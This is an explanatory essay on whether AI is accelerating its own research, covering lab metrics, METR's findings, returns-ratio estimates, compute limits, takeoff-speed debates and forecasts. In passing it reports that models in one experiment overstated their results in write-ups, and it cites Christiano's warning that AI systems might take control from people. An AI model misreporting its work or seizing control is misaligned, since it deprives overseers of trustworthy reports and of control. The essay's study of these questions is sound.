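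Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this figure measures running time, not the output of three extra researchers. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that solves its problem in the same time. A model that did the same work in half the time would lower the figure. OpenAI also found that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. The company expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will delay the rest.

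Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its approved code that AI writes. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that this share rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. But AI's share would be 80% if people wrote as much code as before and AI added four times as much, and the figure doesn't measure whether the extra code was worth having.

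Anthropic has a more informative measure, which Chan and colleagues cite. In August 2026, AI did 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But Anthropic also says it has no system that can design and build its own successor without people, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio*.

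OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reported that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, but only 35% when launching one and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

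OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

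### How much faster is research going?

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI. It spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes extracts in which METR found that Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark results, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

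METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

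Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a reason to look impressive. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

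OpenAI's own figures suggest a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024. That is 17% faster, but the two periods overlap, so the comparison could understate any acceleration.

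Researchers themselves believe the gains are much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the polls were accurate, a researcher who gets 12 times as much done may still have to wait for chips, colleagues or the end of a training run.

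METR had reason to distrust such polls. In 2025, it ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, and it randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Those tools are long out of date and the slowdown probably is too, but people may still be poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

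### Why experiments on AI researchers disagree

If people still supply most of the ideas and judgement, the loop of AI improving AI can't run much faster than those people can work. Several teams have therefore tested whether machines can do these parts of research. The results range from better than the best experts to no better than guessing.

The most impressive result is in choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran them, so programming skill couldn't give a model an advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which amounts to a roughly tenfold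 gain in ten months.

Machines did much worse when they had to invent something. Owen and Bye asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had never seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models came closer to the human method's gain but didn't match it. They already knew that method from their training, so we can't tell from their scores whether they could have invented it.

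In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents even more freedom. They took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day, and when their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, the agents failed in running out of ideas with more than half of their budget for AI use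 unspent.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could tell good research ideas from bad ones without running experiments. They showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so even 60% isn't far above guessing, and the below-chance score may mean little. There is no sign that newer models are better at judging research ideas.

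The studies probably disagree mainly because their models got different feedback. In TasteVal, a model that chose a poor experiment would see the result and could choose a better one next, whereas in TASTE it saw no results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents got results but had to decide whether they answered the question, and whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was bad. Novelty also matters, since Owen and Bye's models could measure how well a method worked but first had to think of one worth measuring.

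The tests also used different models several months apart, which could explain why one agent failed in July and another succeeded in October, but not why newer models did no better on TASTE in November. Feedback doesn't explain everything either, since OpenAI's agents failed at three-quarters of the jobs involving code for running finished models, even though such code is fairly easy to test.

Machines seem able to speed up the middle of the research process, where people have already chosen a goal and results come back quickly. That could still help a great deal if experiments are scarce. But AI development would move at a human pace wherever it needed new ideas or judgement about which question to ask.

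### Is the returns ratio above 1?

If machines could do all of it, progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 1. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes this as the question of whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same.

History offers a way to estimate this. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β), where L is research labour. If that rate is steady, then λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives

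r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour.

For example, if research labour doubled every 12 months and software efficiency doubled every 8.7 months, r would be about 1.38.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) examined estimates made by fitting Jones's equation to past data on computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. In all three fields, much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges were wide and included values below 1.

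Chan and colleagues built on this work. A Chinese summary, 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, puts their central estimates for three subfields at about 1.2 to 1.9. For their main model, as Li and colleagues report, they used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r 1.386. A note in their paper gives a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, r has about a one-in-six chance of being below 1.

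The table shows how much the result depends on the true value within that interval. It assumes that machines do all the research on a fixed number of chips, that β is 1.01, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 25 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
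| 1.386 | 12 days | 18 months |
| 2.094 | 3 hours | 8 months |

A three-hour doubling couldn't happen if it required training a new large model, which takes three months or more. But the table shows that the same data are consistent with both a decade of slowing progress and an explosion that takes less than a year.

Chan and colleagues estimate that, if nothing got in the way, full automation would make progress ten times as fast in about a year and a half. In their model, the speed of progress is proportional to software efficiency raised to the power of 0.39, so a tenfold speed-up requires software to become roughly 370 times as efficient. Exame reports that they think the explosion hasn't begun but that the newest systems are probably getting close to the turning point.

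The data behind these estimates are poor. One estimate for language models used the number of papers on language processing to measure research effort. That number leaves out ideas borrowed from other parts of AI, and a count of one company's staff would leave out what it learned from universities. Such errors can change r a lot because r is a ratio. If true research effort had grown twice as fast as the number of papers, r would be 0.69 instead of 1.386. Ho and Whitfill concluded that more analysis of the same history would not settle the question, and that researchers should run experiments to measure the returns.

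The estimated λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate some work. Perhaps some of the gains attributed to labour came from computing power, which was growing too. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just under 1, although a new fit would probably change β as well.

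Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, thinks the loop is much weaker than these estimates suggest. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he adds that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but helps much less with harder ones.

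This is an argument about λ. A workforce 1,000 times as large makes research about 500 times as fast if λ is 0.9, but only about four times as fast if λ is 0.2. Naam's experimental evidence seems relevant, but he extends it to a billion agents, and better ways of dividing up the work could change the result.

### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

AI systems doing research would have to share chips with their experiments. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered whether finding better algorithms might require fast-growing computing power.

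Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that research speed, R, depends equally on labour, L, and on computing power for experiments, K:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Suppose K stays fixed and L grows 1,000-fold. If σ is 2, research becomes about 266 times as fast. If σ is very close to 1, it becomes about 32 times as fast. If σ is 0.5, its speed only doubles, and no number of extra researchers could increase it further. An r above 1 would not help in that case, because labour would no longer limit progress.

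Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of their model and got opposite results. In the first, labour can easily replace computing power. The second accounts for the growing size of leading AI models, which means the same chips can run fewer full-scale experiments over time. In that version, labour and computing power are complements, so each is of limited use without more of the other.

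Which version is right depends largely on whether results from small models hold in large ones. If they do, a laboratory can test thousands of ideas with little compute and needs full-scale runs only for the best; if they often don't, it needs many more full-scale runs. The data cover only four companies over eleven years, and none of them had anything like a thousandfold increase in labour, so either version requires a long extrapolation.

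OpenAI's recent experience suggests that chips are already scarce. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computers because of the model's hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its people. These answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that researchers would miss a given share of their chips more than the same share of their colleagues.

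Choosing better experiments would let researchers learn more from a limited supply of chips. In TasteVal, a model needed less than half as much computing as the best expert, which has much the same effect on those tasks as doubling the number of chips. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, so training compute, at least, hasn't set a strict limit so far. METR saw no evidence that a lack of data, better algorithms, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in that conclusion, and it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information.

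## Would the change be abrupt or gradual?

The change would probably be gradual from one AI system to the next, but it could still be over within a few years, and most of society would probably change more slowly. "Abrupt" can mean three things here: a jump in capability between successive systems, a short period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence (a short "takeoff"), or a sudden effect on society.

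Fast progress, sudden jumps and rapid social change can each happen without the others. If a company made its AI 10% better every week, no single week would look like a jump, but after a year the AI would be about 140 times better. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the one next to it. A large jump could also come in the middle of a slow takeoff, with years of small improvements before and after it. Society might also take decades to make much use of the resulting AI.

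The change can also look more abrupt to the public than to people inside an AI company, who see models before release. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR described them in November. If the company released only the last model, the public would see one large jump instead of the three smaller ones staff saw. Ord warns that faster self-improvement could make the jumps between releases so large that society would have no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

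### Yudkowsky against Hanson

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for weeks about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff", in which one project's AI might go from unimpressive to far more capable than humanity within weeks or even hours.

Much of his case came from human evolution. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Fairly small changes in design can therefore bring enormous gains in ability. He also pointed out that people have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years without being able to redesign their brains. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have that limit.

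Yudkowsky's favourite illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists stacked uranium and graphite layer by layer, and nothing dramatic happened until each fission set off slightly more than one other on average. When that number reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. So a smooth increase in one quantity can produce a sudden change in behaviour, and the same might happen if the returns ratio rises slightly above 1. But the reaction doubled so quickly because each cycle took only about a tenth of a second, whereas training a large AI model takes months.

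Hanson replied that minds improve mostly by accumulating many pieces of knowledge and skill, few of which matter much on their own. If so, no single insight would let one team outgrow everybody else. Companies also trade and copy each other's ideas, so a project that tried to do everything itself would fall behind. He expected the whole economy to speed up together.

Hanson's own forecast was still fast, though. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years after the rise of farming, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Farming therefore made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. This forecast extrapolates from only two past transitions, and nobody has good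 figures for prehistoric output.

The history of AI since 2008 partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Language models got their abilities from huge amounts of human writing and computing power, and several companies have stayed within months of one another, as Hanson would expect. But one general design has worked for language, images, mathematics and programming, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than the idea that AI is made of many small, separate pieces.

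### Bostrom's ratio and Christiano's test

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort grows tenfold while the work becomes twice as hard, progress becomes five times as fast. If the work instead becomes 20 times as hard, progress slows to half its original speed.

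Bostrom expected the effort put into improving the system to surge once the system did most of that work itself. He gave reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might be low. For example, a program might become much more capable just by running on more of the chips that companies already own, or by reading what people have written. He thought a takeoff lasting decades was improbable.

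The ratio helps show what researchers need to measure, but it doesn't settle much by itself. Recalcitrance is hard to observe separately, so anyone who sees slow progress can attribute it to high recalcitrance. Jones's λ and β are a more precise attempt to measure the same two things, but as we've seen, the data don't yet show which is larger.

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a continuous takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse, and people will already be using it. The world should therefore change a great deal before superintelligence arrives. On this view, AI would have large effects sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

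He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability, so a useful change could appear late and bring a large gain at once. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should find most of the easy gains on the way.

Christiano proposed a test that people on both sides could use. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles output in roughly 23 years.

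AI companies are still too small to have much effect on that figure. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Model*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the revenue of leading AI companies at around $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. Another year at that rate would bring it to about $80 billion, less than a thousandth of world output. So if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy then doubled within a year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test.

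He now considers the first half of that quite possible. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and that he says his clearest forecasting mistake was to expect slower progress. In lectures that month, he also warned of a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He said any number for that risk is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or comparable past event to base it on.

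This doesn't refute his 2018 argument, since slightly worse systems did come first and people do use them heavily. But he predicted the order of events and said little about the time between them. The next improvement in AI may arrive before the economy has responded to the last one.

### How often has technology jumped?

In 2020, AI Impacts published a study of past jumps in nearly 40 technological trends, including ship size, bridge span and explosive power. The researchers projected each earlier trend forward and calculated how many years of ordinary progress each jump equalled. For example, if the record bridge span had been growing by 10 metres a year and a new bridge beat the trend by 500 metres, the jump would equal 50 years of progress. They found ten jumps that clearly equalled more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

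Nuclear weapons made one of the largest jumps, advancing explosive energy per kilogram by the equivalent of several thousand years of earlier progress. But they weren't clearly cheaper for a given blast, so explosive energy per dollar may not have jumped at all. Similarly, a new AI system might be far ahead on mathematics while following the old trend in useful work per dollar.

Ten such events in fewer than 40 trends is not a fair estimate of how common jumps are. The researchers chose many of the trends because somebody had suggested they contained one. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current boom in AI, was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

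*Over eight months of progress in two* examines a more recent candidate, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimates that the model represents more than eight months of progress in two months, which would put it about six months ahead of schedule. Some of that lead may be temporary, because Anthropic may have used unusually large amounts of computing power to train the model, and later models could return to a slower pace. It may also have tuned its models more closely to its own benchmarks than to independent ones, which would exaggerate the gain.

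A jump of six months' progress is tiny beside the jumps of centuries in AI Impacts' list, but measuring in years makes jumps look small in a fast-moving field. Six months of recent AI progress may matter more than 50 years of progress in bridges. The historical record suggests that an enormous jump between two AI systems is unlikely, though it doesn't rule one out, and it is very weak evidence about how long takeoff would last.

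### Forecasts of how long takeoff would last

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start their model when AI can do all AI research and development. They estimate how much this would speed up progress at first, how quickly research gets harder, how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel, and how far software is from its limits.

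Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a summary of the paper, gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means what recent rates would produce in a year, with both better software and more computing power, but in the model all the gains come from software. Progress would be faster still if companies were also adding chips.

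The forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites Ryan Greenblatt's description of what a million-fold improvement might look like. A company would go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

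The AI Futures Project builds its December 2025 model around the skills that research needs. In the model, AI first learns to do all of a company's coding. It then improves its "research taste", its skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher. After that, it improves itself until it is superintelligent. To count as superintelligent, it must beat the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin by which those humans beat a median professional.

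The length of the last stage depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. In the group's newer model, with middle settings and if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the one before. In the earlier model the group built for its *AI 2027* scenario, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take about 13 months in the older model and almost nine years in the newer one.

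Doublings get faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations. The full model also includes improvements in coding and a growing supply of chips, so takeoff can reach superintelligence even when better taste alone wouldn't be enough. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for fully automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, a little over three years apart.

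These forecasts don't all measure the same period, so their lengths aren't directly comparable.

| Forecast | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's earlier model, as Astral Codex Ten describes it | AI can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value | AI can do all of them | About 3 years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year |
| *AI 2027* scenario | AI does all coding | Superintelligence | Within 2027 |
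| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research and development | One year later | 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress; 20% chance of more than 10 |
| AI Futures Project, with Eli Lifland's settings | AI does all of a company's coding | Superintelligence | 26% chance of under 1 year; 43% chance of under 3 |
| Lifland's own view after adjusting the model | The same | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year; 60% chance of under 3 |

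Lifland shortened the model's takeoff partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. He also thought that companies with vast numbers of artificial researchers would move to research that needs fewer experiments.

The weakest input to the model is how quickly research taste improves. The group estimated it from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. But the experiments on AI researchers have given conflicting results about how quickly AI models are gaining this skill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also helped make the model, trusts its estimate of the length of takeoff less than its dates, and he doesn't trust the dates very much.

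METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model for having 33 parameters, compared with eight in the simpler one. One of the 33 could move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. It controls whether AI's time horizon becomes easier to double as it grows. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead accepted much of this criticism in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They admitted that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any would, and began to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers.

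### A forecast that moved by years

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts dramatically after METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. They say that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

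They kept only the simulations that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary was February 2027. The date was later when they also required AI's contribution to have been much smaller in May. Several simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The forecasters' own estimate was a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed development.

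A gap of less than a year between those two milestones would be a very short takeoff. But the filtered simulations depend heavily on one company and on a speed-up that METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, AI's share of the change would raise the pace to only 1.24 times the old rate, so the revision should be much smaller. The group also hasn't worked out why its model gave such a low probability to what happened.

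thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should have moved earlier but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The group's own record is a good reason for caution in both directions. Its December 2025 model had moved full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence about AI. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of it.

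### Does spread through society set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a technology changes the world only as fast as people can adopt it. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to replace layouts built around a central steam engine with layouts designed for many small motors. Hospitals, courts and power companies have even more reason to be careful with AI, since a mistake can do serious harm.

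In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says AI may matter as much as electricity or the industrial revolutions did, but expects its effects to take decades because so many things have to go right before a better model produces a useful result. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalls somebody in Silicon Valley predicting in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers within 18 months, which still hasn't happened nine years later.

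Programming should be one of the easiest fields for AI to spread in, since programmers are technically skilled and their product is digital. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

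Much less of this extra coding reached users. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in coding activity came with a 50% increase in projects and only a 30% increase in releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use didn't rise.

They attribute the gap to the work that people still have to do. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more of one does very little to replace the other. If the two had equal weight in the formula for research speed given earlier, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% as long as human effort stayed the same.

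This is strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what has happened so far. But the estimate covers a period in which people still reviewed the code and decided what to release. If AI took over those jobs too, human effort might stop being the limit. The two sides disagree about how long companies would take to hand them over.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI needs to spread very little to be used in AI research. A laboratory can put a new model to work on its own research the day training ends, without finding customers or waiting for a regulator. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that fewer than 100 top researchers may be behind the biggest innovations in AI today, and that a company could run thousands or millions of artificial ones. Takeoff could then be short even if hospitals and law firms barely changed during it.

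That seems right, though laboratories have bottlenecks of their own. Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains much larger than the speed-up in the company's progress, a gap similar to the one among GitHub's developers, although the staff's figures are unreliable. Laboratories also depend on the outside world for chips, electricity and the money to buy them. If customers adopted AI slowly for long enough, investors might stop funding larger models.

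Slow adoption would also delay AI's harms less than its benefits. A hospital can wait to use an AI system until it trusts it, but the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack can't choose when attackers start using AI. Christiano's worst case, in which AI systems overpower a government, doesn't require businesses to have widely adopted them first. The same technology could therefore cause decades of gradual economic change or one sudden disaster.

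### Which disagreements are about facts?

Many of these disagreements are partly about words, because the people involved could all accept the same facts and still describe them differently. Suppose that superintelligence arrives 18 months after AI takes over all AI research, that each released model is only modestly better than the last, and that world output keeps growing by 3% a year. That is much slower than Yudkowsky's hard takeoff. Bostrom would call it a "moderate" takeoff, because he kept "fast" for one that takes minutes, hours or days. Lifland, who uses "fast" for a takeoff of less than a year from automated coding, wouldn't call it fast either. Christiano's test couldn't be applied until output doubled, and Narayanan could point out that most people's work had hardly changed.

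The word "normal" is similarly unclear. Mounk objects that a change on the scale of electricity sounds fairly abnormal, and Hanson's "gradual" growth would double the world economy in a few months. Forecasters also date different events. thezvi distinguishes, among others, the arrival of a system with certain abilities, its first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. Two forecasters may agree even if one expects the system to arrive in 2027 and the other expects its first large physical effect in 2040.

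Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used words the same way. Yudkowsky argued that one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson doubted it, and the success of several rival companies so far supports his view. Forecasters of takeoff disagree about whether AI's research taste will improve faster than ideas get harder to find, and experiments could help settle this. Narayanan and Christiano disagree about whether people will still control how the most capable systems are deployed. If people keep that control, society could still have decades to adapt even if takeoff lasts only a year or two.

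## Could we measure a singularity while it was happening?

People living through an intelligence explosion could probably tell that AI was improving faster than before, but not whether the acceleration would continue. The usual measures of AI progress have no natural scale, and they are least accurate for the newest models. Economic statistics use better-established methods but would probably come too late to warn anyone.

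### The same progress can have three shapes

Even if researchers agreed on which of two AI systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide by how much. Ord argues that there is no agreed way to put a number on that difference, and that the choice of numbers can change the apparent shape of progress.

In chess, for example, statisticians can give each player a strength, defined so that one player's odds of beating another equal the ratio of their strengths (leaving draws aside). The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the strength. The table shows an imaginary chess program that starts with a rating of 2,000, the same as its opponent's, and gains 400 points in each period.

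| Periods | Elo rating | Strength | Games won against the same opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 2,800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The program's rating rises in a straight line, its strength grows exponentially, and its share of games won almost stops rising. All three columns describe the same program, so calling its progress "exponential" means little without saying which scale is being used.

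The same goes for super-exponential growth. If strength follows e^(t²), its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but its logarithm is t², which grows more slowly than any exponential. Taking the logarithm doesn't remove a finite-time singularity, because if strength reached infinity on some date, its logarithm would too. But a measure with a maximum, such as the share of games won, which can't go above 100%, would stay finite even if strength became infinite.

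The measurement also depends on which abilities we count. Ord mentions François Chollet's view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it has. On that view, a model that reached the same score from a thousandth of the examples would have improved enormously, but an ordinary test would show no change.

### When infinity only means a perfect score

Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates and disappears in others. They call it a coordinate singularity. The infinity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates.

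Ord thinks some measures of AI could have coordinate singularities too. His example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. Suppose a machine does one task an hour and fails at 10% of them, and its makers then cut the failure rate by one percentage point a month. Its reliability rises steadily from 90% to 95% after five months, 99% after nine and 100% after ten, while its mean time between failures goes from 10 hours to 20, then 100, then infinity.

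That is a hyperbola, like von Foerster's population curve. Someone who plotted just the time between failures would see a finite-time singularity, even though a machine had only stopped making mistakes at one kind of job.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, has a similar weakness. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the times of those who succeed to estimate how long each task takes a person. It then runs an AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon might complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour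 tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and among tasks of about that length it always completed a third, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

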